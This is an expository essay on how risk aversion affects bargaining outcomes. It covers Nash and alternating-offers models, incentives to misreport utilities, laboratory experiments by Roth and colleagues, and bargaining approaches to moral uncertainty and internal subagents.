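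We could tell the three people apart by offering them gambles that guarantee something, or by asking them to compare improvements without any gambling, such as going from nothing to 50 cents and from 50 cents to a dollar. In *A Criterion for Comparing Strength of Preference with an Application to Bargaining* (1992), Hans Peters develops a criterion of the second kind, called "improving faster than", for decisions in which risk plays no explicit part. Driesen and colleagues point out that their results on risk aversion still hold without lotteries if we read the curve as the diminishing value of money. On that reading, a party gets less because a small share already gives it most of what it wants.

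## Models of offers, counter-offers and misreported preferences

Nash's theory doesn't model offers, so it can't be used to explain how risk aversion would cost a negotiator money. The alternating-offers game, which Volij and Winter used to compare delay with breakdown, does model them. The more risk-averse party usually gets less in this game too, but risk aversion is the cause only if rejecting an offer is itself risky.

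### The alternating-offers game

Ariel Rubinstein published the game in 1982. The parties take turns proposing a division until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. We begin with the version in which refusing an offer causes delay, again with a discount factor of 0.9 per round.

If one party could bind itself to hold out for 80 cents of a dollar, the other could do no better than take 20, and the same is true of any other split. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubt that negotiators can often bind themselves like this. They therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which neither party relies on a threat it wouldn't want to carry out.

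In the running example, write *x* for the cautious party's share when the neutral party proposes and *y* for its share when it proposes itself. Each proposer offers just enough that the other party would not rather wait a round and propose:

√*x* = 0.9√*y*

1 − *y* = 0.9(1 − *x*)

Squaring the first equation gives *x* = 0.81*y*, and the solution is *x* ≈ 0.30 and *y* ≈ 0.37. If the neutral party goes first, it offers 30 cents and the cautious party accepts at once. A risk-neutral party in the same position would get 47 cents.

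Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that there is no other equilibrium. Let *Y* be the most that the cautious party could get in any equilibrium when it proposes. When it responds, it accepts any offer above 0.81*Y*, because it can get at most *Y* by waiting a round. The neutral party can therefore keep at least 1 − 0.81*Y* when it proposes, so when it responds it refuses anything below 0.9(1 − 0.81*Y*). That leaves the cautious proposer with at most 0.1 + 0.729*Y*, so *Y* ≤ 0.1 + 0.729*Y*, which gives *Y* ≤ 0.37. The same argument in reverse shows that the cautious proposer can't get less than 0.37 either.

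The next table shows how the cautious party's share changes as the rounds get shorter and the discount factor approaches 1.

| Discount factor per round | Cautious party responds | Cautious party proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.143 | 0.571 |
| 0.9 | 0.299 | 0.369 |
| 0.99 | 0.330 | 0.337 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

When rounds are long, who proposes first matters more than who is more risk-averse. As rounds get shorter, the advantage of proposing first disappears and the shares approach the Nash solution.

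The two equations set each party's utility from the other's proposal at 0.9 times its utility from its own, so the product of the two utilities is the same under both proposals, about 0.383. The proposals lie on either side of the division with the largest product, 0.385, and approach it as the delay shrinks.

The argument depends on money being finely divisible. Binmore and colleagues show that if two risk-neutral parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and their discount factor is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. They think this rarely matters, since people usually notice small differences in money more readily than tiny delays.

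### Delay and breakdown

The equation *x* = 0.81*y* would also describe a risk-neutral party with a discount factor of 0.81. In *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game*, Kohlscheen and O'Connell (2008) show more generally that if a party's utility is its share raised to the power *a*, a discount factor of *δ* is equivalent to a discount factor of *δ*^(1/*a*) for a risk-neutral party. With very short rounds, this amounts to dividing the party's discount rate by *a*. A party with square-root utility and a discount rate of 5% a year would therefore split the dollar evenly with a risk-neutral party whose rate is 10%.

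*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares the version with delay to one with a risk of breakdown. If each refusal has a 10% chance of ending the talks, the equations for the running example stay the same, with 0.9 as the probability that talks continue. Both versions lead to the Nash solution as the rounds shorten, but the cautious party is weak because it is impatient in the version with delay and because it dislikes risk in the version with breakdown, since the utilities have different meanings.

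Refusing an offer is a gamble when it might end the talks, and the square-root utility function describes how the party chooses among gambles. When refusing only causes delay, each outcome is a share *x* at a date *t*, both known for certain. The party's attitude to risk then doesn't affect its choices, because only its ranking of these outcomes matters. √*x* × 0.9^*t* ranks them exactly as *x* × 0.81^*t* does, because the second is the square of the first. We could therefore describe the same party as having a curved utility function, or a straight one and less patience.

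This affects how we should read Roth (1985), in *A Note on Risk Aversion in a Perfect Equilibrium Model of Bargaining*. Kohlscheen and O'Connell report that Roth, there and in a 1989 paper, found that greater risk aversion reduces a party's share in the alternating-offers game. The reason is much the same as for the Nash solution. Suppose a party is just willing to accept *x*, so that *u*(*x*) = 0.9*u*(*y*). If we replace *u* with *k*(*u*), where *k* is increasing and concave and *k*(0) = 0, then

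*k*(0.9*u*(*y*)) ≥ 0.9*k*(*u*(*y*)).

The party now likes *x* at least as much as waiting for *y*, so its opponent can offer it less.

In *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, Osborne points out that Roth's change affects more than attitudes to risk. A risk-neutral party with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between 90 cents now and a dollar next round. A party with square-root utility and the same discount factor would accept 81 cents now. To change only the attitude to risk, we have to take the square root of the whole discounted utility, which gives √*x* × 0.949^*t*. This party would accept 90 cents now, so it bargains as the risk-neutral party does and gets 47 cents as the responder. Osborne notes that a change in risk attitude alone can't affect the opponent's payoff in a game like this, where neither party acts at random.

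The same is true if delay costs each party a fixed sum per round, such as a lawyer's fee. Binmore and colleagues report that the party with the lower fee gets the whole dollar if it proposes first, and all but one round's fee if it responds. A curved utility function for money net of fees doesn't change how a party ranks sure outcomes, so the more cautious party can take nearly everything if its fee is lower.

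The threat of breakdown also determines what belongs in the disagreement point. Suppose the cautious party would receive 20 cents if some outside event ended the talks. The Nash solution then gives it 56 cents, compared with 60 for a risk-neutral party in its place. If the cautious party could get the 20 cents only by walking out, however, threatening to leave would not help it, because it could get 33 cents by staying. According to the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues, the option to walk out affects the outcome only if it is worth more than the bargain. If the cautious party could get 40 cents elsewhere, its opponent would have to offer it 40.

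### Games with other rules

The cautious party also does worse in some games without alternating offers. In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), each party chooses how tough to be. Being tougher increases a party's share but also the chance that talks fail. The party with the larger share has more to lose from failure and so has less reason to be tough, which pushes two identical parties towards an even split.

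In Rasmusen's simplest example, each party's share is its fraction of the total toughness, and the chance of breakdown is the total divided by 12. Two risk-neutral parties each choose a toughness of 3, so talks fail half the time. If one party instead has square-root utility, that party gets 41 cents of each dollar when talks succeed, and talks fail only 41% of the time. Its share is still 41 cents in a variant where the chance of breakdown can be as small as we like. The disadvantage is about half as large as under the Nash solution, even though the cause is again a fear of breakdown.

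In 1984 Hervé Moulin designed a game that leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The parties bid probabilities for the right to propose first. If the other party refuses the winner's proposal, it can demand the whole dollar, but gets it only with the probability that the winner bid. The winner therefore has to offer a share worth as much as that gamble. In the running example both parties bid 62%, and the cautious party gets 38 cents. Binmore and colleagues mention the objection that such an auction is hardly bargaining in the usual sense.

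### An exception that depends on other income

Kohlscheen and O'Connell also present a case in which risk aversion increases a party's share. Both parties discount the future by about 1% a round, and the risk-averse one has its own income of 95 cents a round. As its risk aversion increases from zero, its share as the responder rises from about 2 cents to about 4. They explain that Roth's proof assumes *k*(0) = 0. In their family of utility functions, making a party more risk-averse also moves the point at which its utility is zero, so the assumption fails.

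Their example relies on an unusual assumption about delay. When deciding whether to accept, the party compares the utility of its income plus its share now with 99% of the utility of its income plus its share next round. If it refuses, it therefore also loses 1% of the utility of its own income, so even a risk-neutral party gets only 2 cents.

If the party could spend its own income while it waited, a refusal would delay only the gain from the deal. The risk-neutral party would then get 50 cents and the most cautious one in the example would still get about 4 cents, so risk aversion would again be a disadvantage. The exception may apply when a dispute ties up assets that a party already owns, but it doesn't show that wealth in general turns risk aversion into an advantage.

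### An exception without compromise

Osborne's own model is a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give in. Two people can produce a steady flow of income over a fixed period, but only once they agree how to split it. Each demands more than half and can then only hold out or give in, and both lose income while they wait. Neither knows how risk-averse the other is. Everyone ranks sure outcomes in the same way, so people differ only in their attitudes to risk.

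Suppose each person demands two thirds. At the start, a risk-neutral person is willing to wait another 1% of the period if the opponent has about a 1% chance of giving in during that time. A person whose utility is the square root of total income needs a chance of about 1.2%. In equilibrium, people give in at unpredictable times, and the more risk-averse give in earlier.

Suppose workers bargain with employers in this way, and some of the employers become more risk-averse. These employers will hold out only if workers give in sooner, so in equilibrium workers must give in sooner on average. But then other employers can wait longer, which leaves the less risk-averse workers worse off. Nothing changes for the more risk-averse workers, who give in early anyway. This is the opposite of what happens under the Nash solution.

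If everyone belongs to a single group whose members bargain with one another, the effect reverses, and the less risk-averse members gain when others become more risk-averse. Osborne concludes that the direction of the effect depends on the structure of the negotiation.

A party in this model may also want to seem more cautious than it is. If an opponent mistakes a risk-neutral person for the square-root type, the opponent gives in faster than necessary. The risk-neutral person can then expect about 36% of the total income by holding out to the end, compared with 33% by giving in immediately. Osborne lets people choose between two opening demands and finds no equilibrium in which cautious and bold people choose different ones. If both demands are above one half, bold people would gain by copying cautious ones.

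I would give these results less weight than the ones for alternating offers. Two people who each demand two thirds can't settle on half, although most negotiators would try to. The workers also have no reason of their own to give in sooner when employers become more cautious. They do so only because no other behaviour would be an equilibrium. This is common in games where people act at random, but it makes the result less convincing as a prediction.

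### Hiding caution from an arbitrator

An arbitrator who wants to apply the Nash solution has to find out the parties' utilities, and asking for them gives the cautious party a reason to lie. This table shows the cautious party's share in the running example for each pair of reports:

| Cautious party reports | Neutral party reports *x* | Neutral party reports √*x* |
|---|---|---|
| √*x* (the truth) | 33 cents | 50 cents |
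| *x* | 50 cents | 67 cents |

Whatever the neutral party reports, the cautious party gets 17 cents more by claiming to be risk-neutral. The neutral party does best by telling the truth. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, proved a general version of this result for two parties who divide a single good and may report only concave utility functions. Each does best to claim risk neutrality by reporting a linear one, whatever the other reports, so they split the good evenly.

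The proof follows from risk sensitivity. Reporting a more concave utility function has the same effect on the agreement as being more risk-averse, which can only help the opponent. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the risk-averse party therefore also gains by hiding its risk aversion. Reporting a linear utility function raises its share from 38 cents to 50 cents.

The relative utilitarian solution isn't risk sensitive, and a party can gain much more from a different lie. Suppose it reports that its utility rises by 1.05 per dollar up to 90 cents and by 0.55 per dollar after that. This function is slightly concave, so the party is claiming to be a little risk-averse. Against a truthful, risk-neutral opponent, it gets 90 cents.

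Gómez describes the even split under the Nash solution as biased in favour of the more risk-averse party, which has more room to misreport. He also questions the restriction to concave reports, since someone willing to lie about their utility function could also claim to love risk. In his version, the parties may report any increasing function, and if the reported utilities don't form a convex set, a coin flip decides who gets everything.

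Any division can then be an equilibrium if each party likes it at least as much as the coin flip. In the running example, the coin flip is worth 50 cents to the neutral party and 25 to the cautious one, so the cautious party can end up with anything from 25 to 50 cents.

Reporting first also helps. The Nash solution always gives a party at least half of its highest reported utility. If the neutral party commits to a utility function on which 75 cents is worth half as much as a dollar, the cautious party has to leave it 75 cents or accept the coin flip. If the cautious party reports first, it can secure 50 cents in the same way. The more cautious party may therefore still do worse, because it dislikes the coin flip more.

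When there are several goods, the parties can also lie about which ones they want. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, shows that if each party started with half of every good, and so with the same income, trading at market prices would lead to an allocation that is also an equilibrium of the misreporting game. This holds for a class of bargaining rules that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

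For example, suppose Ann and Bob divide a barrel of wine and a barrel of oil. Bob's utility is *w*^(1/4) × *o*^(3/4), where *w* and *o* are his shares of the wine and the oil. Ann prefers wine, and her utility is the square root of *w*^(3/4) × *o*^(1/4), where *w* and *o* are her shares. If both report honestly, the Nash solution gives Ann 60% of the wine and 14% of the oil. In the market, she would trade a quarter-barrel of oil for a quarter-barrel of wine and end up with 75% of the wine and 25% of the oil. Honest reports would also give her these market shares if her utility didn't include the square root.

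The market allocation depends only on how Ann and Bob rank bundles of wine and oil, so Ann's caution doesn't disadvantage her there. But the market allocation may not be the only equilibrium outcome. Kıbrıs reports that the equilibria in which both parties report linear utilities match market allocations, and Gómez notes that Sobel also found equilibria in which the reported utilities are not both linear.

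## What laboratory experiments found

Roth says theories like Nash's are unusually hard to test with data from real negotiations because cautious negotiators have reasons to hide their caution, and outsiders can rarely observe it anyway. For example, we can look up what wage a union agreed to, but not how its negotiator feels about risk. Roth and his colleagues got around this problem in the laboratory, both by designing negotiations in which attitudes to risk make no difference and by measuring those attitudes before the bargaining started.

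### Bargaining with risk aversion taken out

In a 1979 experiment by Roth and Malouf, pairs of people bargained over lottery tickets instead of money. Each person had their own cash prize. Someone who got 70% of the tickets had a 70% chance of winning their prize, and otherwise got nothing. If the two didn't agree in time, both got nothing.

Losing the lottery is therefore the same as failing to agree, and in that case risk aversion makes no difference. With only two possible outcomes, a person's utility is just their percentage of the tickets. The Nash solution and many related theories give each person 50%. The size of the prizes shouldn't matter, nor should knowing the other person's prize.

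People who knew only their own prize agreed on splits very close to 50–50, as did people who knew both prizes when the prizes were equal. But when the prizes were unequal and both people knew it, the agreements clustered around two splits, 50–50 and the one that gave both people the same expected winnings.

Economists call agreements like these focal points, because they stand out to both sides and each can expect the other to settle on them. Roth and Murnighan studied them further in 1982, with one player competing for $20 and the other for $5. Giving 20% of the tickets to the $20 player and 80% to the $5 player makes the expected winnings $4 each. The experimenters varied what each player knew. This second focal point appeared only when the $5 player knew both prizes, whether or not the $20 player did.

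Knowing both prizes didn't always make the $5 players better off. When players were unsure what their opponents knew, $5 players who knew both prizes got more tickets in the agreements they reached, but they reached agreement less often, and the two effects cancelled out. Disagreement was most common, at 33%, when the $5 player knew both prizes, the $20 player did not, and the $5 player was unaware that the $20 player didn't know. The $20 player might honestly doubt that the other prize was so small, and the $5 player couldn't tell whether the doubt was a bluff.

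Roth at first expected to explain the 1979 results with ordinary game theory, since people who know more can also say more while they bargain. A 1981 experiment counted against this explanation. The players knew each other's prizes in units of an artificial commodity. This information gave them the same strategic options as knowing the cash values, but it didn't affect the agreements in the same way. Roth concludes that focal points are partly social and depend on which demands both people regard as credible.

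These experiments make it harder to infer risk aversion from the outcome of any negotiation. A cluster of agreements gave one person about 80% of the tickets in a game where risk aversion could not have played a part, so an uneven split doesn't show that one side is more cautious than the other. An even split doesn't show that the two sides are equally cautious either, because 50–50 is also a focal point.

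Roth adds that nearly all known departures from expected utility theory involve three or more outcomes, so a two-prize lottery should exclude those too. Whether it does depends on how we extend the Nash solution to people who weight probabilities. If we multiply their weighted probabilities, as Volij and Winter do, two people with different weights should get different numbers of tickets. If each side instead compares risks of breakdown, as Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra propose, both people should get 50%. The tight cluster at 50–50 fits the second approach better, although a habit of splitting things evenly would also produce it.

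### Putting risk aversion back in

Testing the effect of risk aversion requires a third outcome in the game. *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, 1985) reports three experiments in which disagreement paid a different amount from losing the lottery.

The experimenters first gave people a set of risky choices, such as taking $5 for sure or entering a lottery that paid either $16 or $4. Even with such small sums, people differed significantly in how much risk they would take. The experimenters then paired more risk-averse people with less risk-averse ones and had them bargain in two kinds of game. Disagreement paid more than losing in the first, so greater caution should help, but less than losing in the second, where greater caution should hurt. The prediction was that the more risk-averse person would get better terms in the first game than in the second.

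The results supported this prediction, but Murnighan and colleagues describe the support as modest. They found that focal points mattered more than risk aversion for the sums they used.

We can calculate the size of the effect the Nash solution predicts for prizes like these. Suppose two people bargain over how to divide the tickets in a lottery for $16. In game A, the loser gets $4 and disagreement pays each person $5. In game B, the loser gets $5 and disagreement pays each person $4. The table shows what percentage of the tickets different people would get against a risk-neutral opponent. The second column measures their caution as the chance of winning $16 (and otherwise $4) that they would value as much as a sure $5.

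| Person's utility | Chance worth a sure $5 | Tickets in game A | Tickets in game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* (risk-neutral) | 8% | 50% | 50% |
| √*x* | 12% | 52% | 48% |
| log *x* | 16% | 54% | 45% |
| −1/*x* | 27% | 59% | 36% |
| *x*, but disagreement feels like losing another $2 | 8% | 42% | 41% |

For the person with square-root utility, the two games differ by only 4 percentage points, while moving from one focal point to the other in the 1982 experiment changed a person's tickets by 30 points. A modest effect is therefore roughly what the theory predicts for prizes like these, unless people are very risk-averse.

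The prediction also depends heavily on the middle prize. If it were $8 instead of $5, the person with square-root utility would get 54% of the tickets in game A and 40% in game B. Risk aversion makes little difference in the table because $4 and $5 are so close together. Roth limits his comparison of risk aversion with focal points to the range of prizes in the experiments, and acknowledges that risk aversion might matter more with larger prizes. The $8 example suggests that the spacing of the prizes may matter as much as their size.

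### Caution or a dislike of conflict

The last row of the table represents someone who is risk-neutral but finds a failed negotiation unpleasant. When two people divide a dollar, it's hard to tell such a person from a risk-averse one. If they mind a breakdown as much as losing 33 cents, the Nash solution gives them 33 cents against a risk-neutral opponent, the same amount as the person with square-root utility gets.

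Comparing two games separates these explanations. Someone who dislikes conflict, is shy or haggles badly does about equally badly in both games. Only a risk-averse person should do better than a risk-neutral one in game A and worse in game B. The modest result of Murnighan and colleagues is therefore more informative than a much larger one from a single game, where any of these traits could explain why cautious people got less money.

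Errors in measuring risk aversion would make the effect look smaller than it is. Suppose half of the subjects are cautious and half are bold, and the test classifies each person correctly three times in four. When the experimenter pairs a "cautious" person with a "bold" one, both labels are right about 56% of the time and both are wrong about 6% of the time. In the remaining pairs, the two people are the same type. The average measured effect would be half its true size. A real difference of 9 points between the games would look like 4 or 5, which focal points could easily hide.

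The theory also assumes that the two people know each other's attitudes to risk. If they don't, the effect in game A may be smaller, because van Damme and Lang's theorem rules out an advantage for very cautious people when the parties always agree. Real bargainers sometimes fail to agree, so very cautious people could still have some advantage.

Another difficulty is that someone who thinks about their total wealth should hardly be risk-averse over $16. If a person has $1,000 and their utility is the square root of everything they own, they would value a sure $5 as much as an 8.36% chance of the larger prize, compared with 8.33% for a risk-neutral person. In game A, they would get 50.01% of the tickets. The differences that Murnighan and colleagues measured must therefore come from people who judge small gains separately from their wealth. The same people might be more or less cautious about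 a salary or a house, so we can't infer from their choices over $5 how risk aversion would affect those negotiations.

The experiments also tested the theory of risky agreements, not the original theorem, which is about dividing something with certainty. Of the two games, Game B is closer to dividing a dollar, where disagreement is also the worst outcome. But how people divide a dollar also depends on how each person values every possible share, which the lottery games leave out. The results make the original theorem more plausible as a prediction, since it relies on the same reasoning as the theory tested, but they don't measure how much money a cautious person would lose.

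### When one person bears the risk

Embrey and colleagues studied a different kind of negotiation, in which one person gets a fixed payment and the other gets whatever is left of a total that is uncertain when they bargain. White predicted that bearing the risk in this situation could strengthen a cautious party's position. The table shows what the Nash solution predicts when the person receiving the fixed payment is risk-neutral and the total averages a dollar.

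| Total (equal chances) | Average amount a square-root party keeps | Sure amount worth the same to it | Average amount a risk-neutral party keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for certain | 33 cents | 33 cents | 50 cents |
| 80 cents or $1.20 | 37 cents | 34 cents | 50 cents |
| 60 cents or $1.40 | 48 cents | 37 cents | 50 cents |

As the risk grows, the party with square-root utility keeps more on average, enough to make it better off despite the risk. In the experiment by Embrey and colleagues, the people who bore the risk received a premium that increased with the risk. In some cases they did better than they would have if the total had been certain. There was also more disagreement when the total was risky.

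However, Embrey and colleagues found that less risk-averse people benefited more from bearing the risk, whereas in the table risk benefits the cautious party and does nothing for the risk-neutral one. The premium is therefore unlikely to come only from White's mechanism, in which a cautious party holds out because an extra cent is worth so much to it when the total turns out to be low.

A shared sense that people deserve something for taking a risk would fit the results better. Suppose everyone who bears the risk gets an extra 5 cents, whatever their attitude to risk. If the total is either 80 cents or $1.20, the risk-neutral person is better off by the full 5 cents, while the person with square-root utility gains the equivalent of only about 2 cents because they dislike the risk that comes with the money. Under such a norm, the people who mind risk least would benefit most.

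This would also be a kind of focal point, since both people would see the payment as a reasonable demand. They might still disagree about its size, which could explain why negotiations over risky totals fail more often. If so, the experiment confirms White's prediction about who gets the premium, but not the reason for it.

The result also matters for the original theorem. In the table, the more cautious party keeps less on average at every level of risk, but the gap narrows from 17 cents to 2 as the risk grows. If less cautious people gain more from the risk, as they did in the experiment, the gap should widen.

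### What people expect from a breakdown

In many disputes, such as those that go to court, the outcome is uncertain if bargaining breaks down. What someone will accept to avoid a breakdown then depends on how likely they think they are to win, as well as on how they feel about risk.

Suppose two people are bargaining over a dollar, and if talks fail, an arbitrator will give all of it to one of them. A risk-neutral person who thinks they have a 50% chance of winning should accept no less than 50 cents. A person with square-root utility and the same belief would accept as little as 25 cents, and so would a risk-neutral person who thinks they have only a 25% chance. An economist who sees only that someone accepted 25 cents can't tell whether they were risk-averse or pessimistic about their chances.

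Optimism can also cancel out risk aversion. If the person with square-root utility thinks they have a 70% chance of winning, they will hold out for 49 cents, almost as much as the risk-neutral person with a 50% chance. This seems to happen in practice. On average, laboratory subjects are risk-averse but optimistic about uncertain outcomes, and when both are measured in the same bargaining experiment, optimism has the larger effect. Optimists are significantly more likely to end up in dispute.

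The theorem compares two people who agree on what will happen if talks fail, which is a reason to be careful about applying it outside the laboratory. If the more cautious person is also more optimistic, they may hold out longer and get the larger share, and this would not contradict the theorem.

People may even prefer a riskier breakdown. *Prospect theory, fairness, and the escalation of conflict at negotiation impasse* (Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti, 2019) reports an experiment in which the disadvantaged person could escalate the conflict if talks reached an impasse. Escalation was costly for both people, and a random draw decided who won. People escalated more often when the outcome was riskier, whereas people who disliked risk should have escalated less often.

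Miettinen and colleagues had predicted this from a model in which people dislike being behind, but each extra dollar behind hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of being behind is the square root of the gap. Being $4 behind for certain then causes a pain of 2. A coin flip between being level and being $8 behind causes an average pain of about 1.4, so the person would rather flip the coin.

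Experiments that measure risk aversion with private lotteries can mispredict bargaining, because a lottery has no opponent to fall behind. Under the Nash solution, a person with square-root utility settles for 33 cents of a dollar because they are afraid of losing it. But if they see the other person's 67 cents and feel cheated, they may be more willing to risk a breakdown than their lottery choices suggest.

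## Subagents and moral theories as bargainers

Nash's rule is also useful when nobody is negotiating. Someone may be unsure which of two moral theories is true, or may want both to save the world and to play video games. We can model such a person as a group of parts, each with its own utility function, and use a bargaining rule to work out what the whole person should do. The outcome depends only on the parts' utility functions, their weights and the disagreement point, not on resentment or bluffing.

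### Moral theories as bargainers

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as bargainers in the decisions of someone who is unsure which theory is true. The most popular rule for such a person is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. They score each option by each theory, then average the scores, weighting each theory by the probability they give to its being true. Unlike the Nash solution, this rule requires a common unit for the theories' scores, and many philosophers doubt that one exists.

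With two theories, credences *p*₁ and *p*₂ become exponents, and the agent maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂.

This is the weighted Nash solution, with credence as bargaining power. If we split a theory into two identical copies and divide its credence between them, the product stays the same.

Scale invariance also makes it harder for an unlikely theory to dominate a decision. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) imagine a donor with very low credence in a religion that values saving a soul astronomically more than saving a life. If the donor averages the theories' scores, weighted by credence, even a tiny credence in the religion may send all the money to missionaries. Under the Nash solution, multiplying one theory's utilities by a trillion doesn't change the outcome. However, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that with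 some disagreement points, a theory with 1% credence can still determine the decision.

Moral theories can't walk out of talks, so the modeller has to choose the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates without settling on one:

- the anti-utopia point, at which each theory gets its own worst result from the available options, or from the efficient ones;
- the random dictator, a lottery that each theory wins with a probability equal to its credence, after which the agent does what the winning theory likes best;
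- some fixed outcome, such as doing nothing.

### Aversion to moral risk

Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted average of log(*u* − *d*). Because the logarithm is concave, the agent prefers options that score fairly well on every theory to options that score very well on one and badly on another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this moral risk aversion. It belongs to the agent as a whole and occurs even if every theory is risk-neutral.

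In their example, an agent has equal credence in two theories. Act *b* is worth 2 according to the first theory and 1 according to the second. Act *a* has the same values if a coin lands heads, but if it lands tails, *a* is worth 1 according to the first theory and 2 according to the second. Both acts have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5. But if disagreement is worth nothing, the Nash product is 1.5 for *a* and only 1.41 for *b*, because *a* has an expected value of 1.5 according to both theories.

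Greaves and Cotton-Barratt first consider a case that supports this attitude. James wants to divide a charitable budget between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare, and under each of his two theories, every dollar to the favoured cause is equally valuable. If he maximises expected choiceworthiness, he must give everything to one cause unless the two are tied. With the anti-utopia point, the Nash solution divides the money in proportion to his credences, which is how many donors would like to divide theirs.

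But James would satisfy the Nash solution equally well by tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving the whole budget to the winner. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin, and they count this against the approach.

This objection assumes that both theories are risk-neutral about money. If either is risk-averse, both theories rank some split above the coin toss, so the Nash solution selects a split over the coin toss. The split is no longer proportional, because the risk-averse theory gets less.

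The 2019 paper tentatively concludes that at least one version of expected choiceworthiness is better than bargaining. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves the question open.

### Geometric rationality

*Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) groups Nash bargaining with several other methods that maximise a geometric mean, or equivalently an average logarithm. For an agent made of subagents, this means maximising the weighted geometric mean of their utilities, measured from a zero point such as disagreement. If the weights sum to 1, this is the same formula as above.

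For example, suppose two thirds of a person wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. If both parts value every hour equally, the person spends a third of their time on games. If the gaming part's enjoyment instead grows with the square root of the time spent playing, games get only a fifth of the person's time.

A composite like this can strictly prefer a lottery to each of the lottery's possible outcomes. Suppose one option is worth 1 to the first part and 0 to the second, and another option is the reverse. Each option gives a geometric mean of 0, while a coin flip between them gives one half. No agent that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms has such a preference, which was the basis of Peitler's objection to coin flips. Garrabrant accepts the conflict and rejects the independence axiom, according to which mixing the same third option into two lotteries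 shouldn't change which one is better.

His example is a couple who would choose Boston, which Bob prefers, over Atlanta, which Alice prefers. They then learn that Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like far more than either city. They decide to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get the job, because Bob already does well in most of the possible futures. This reversal occurs, for example, if Bob's utilities are 5 in Boston, 1 in Atlanta and 10 in California, and Alice's are 1, 4 and 1. Without the chance of a job, Boston has the larger product of utilities, 5 against 4. With it, the product of expected utilities is 13.1 if they choose Atlanta as the fallback and 9 if they choose Boston.

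If the job fell through and the couple recalculated, they would pay to switch back to Boston, and an outsider could make money from their changes of mind. They avoid this by sticking to the original plan.

The result also depends on how we divide an agent into parts. Garrabrant imagines that the person who likes video games could be in any of five situations, in which an hour of work does 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units of good. If a single part wants as many hours of games as possible on average, the person plays all the time in the two situations where work does least good and never in the others, so they play 40% of the time on average. But someone who wants to play games usually wants to play in the situation they are actually in. Garrabrant therefore replaces this part with five smaller ones, one for each situation, and the average rises to 46%.

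We could also represent the wish for some play in every situation by giving a single part square-root utility for the hours of play in each situation. By my calculation, the average share of time spent on play then falls to 33%. Modeling this wish as several parts therefore increases play time, while modeling it as one risk-averse part reduces it.

Two composites that bargain as units can also reach a different result than all their parts would in a single bargain, because each composite measures its gain from its own disagreement value.

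### How much of a budget a cautious theory gets

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a banker who plans to donate most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours protecting future generations from climate change. If each theory values every dollar equally, health gets 60% of the budget under either the anti-utopia or the random-dictator point.

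Now suppose the health theory has square-root utility for its share. If disagreement is worth nothing to either theory, we can use the earlier formula for power functions, multiplying each exponent by the credence in that theory. The health theory's exponent is 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 and the climate theory's is 0.4, so health gets 0.3/0.7, or about 43%.

With the random-dictator disagreement point, the health theory's fallback is a 60% chance of the whole budget. It values this as much as a sure 36%, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. The climate theory values its 40% chance as much as a sure 40%, so it accepts any agreement that gives health no more than 60%. Health's share can therefore be anywhere from 36% to 60%, and the Nash solution sets it at almost exactly 50%.

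Lloyd derives this half and says that the anti-utopia point implies the same. The second claim seems to be a mistake, because he cites a result of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt that covers only two options and the lotteries between them. The banker can also divide her budget, so the anti-utopia figure is 43%.

The next table extends the calculation to other credences. Only the figures for Lloyd's credence of one half come from the literature. The last column uses expected choiceworthiness, with each theory's scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This is the relative utilitarian solution with credences as weights.

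| Credence in the cautious theory | Nash, disagreement worth nothing | Nash, random dictator | Rescaled expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 25% | 25% | 11% |
| 50% | 33% | 37% | 25% |
| 60% | 43% | 50% | 56% |
| 90% | 82% | 89% | 100% |

A risk-neutral theory would get a share of the budget equal to its credence in both Nash columns, so the cautious theory gets less than a risk-neutral one would in every row. When its credence is high, the cautious theory does better if the disagreement point is a random dictator than if it is worthless to both sides. When its credence is low, it does worse, because a random dictator gives it only a small chance of controlling the budget. With square-root utility, a 10% chance of the whole budget is worth only as much as a sure 1% of it.

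How much the cautious theory loses also depends on how much the agent decides at once. Suppose the credences are equal and disagreement means that neither theory gets any of the money under discussion. If the banker allocates her whole budget in one decision, the cautious theory gets 33%. If she allocates it in ten equal instalments, without looking ahead, the theory gets 33% of the first instalment, 45% of the second and 49% of the last, which adds up to 47% of the whole budget over all ten. After the first instalment the theory already has some money, so each later bargain puts less at risk.

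This is an instance of what Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund homeless support or work against human extinction. Her two theories disagree about both choices, but each assigns much higher stakes to a different one. If she treats the choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one decision, the solution follows each theory on the choice where it has more at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no principled way to decide how many choices to treat as one decision, short of planning a whole life at once.

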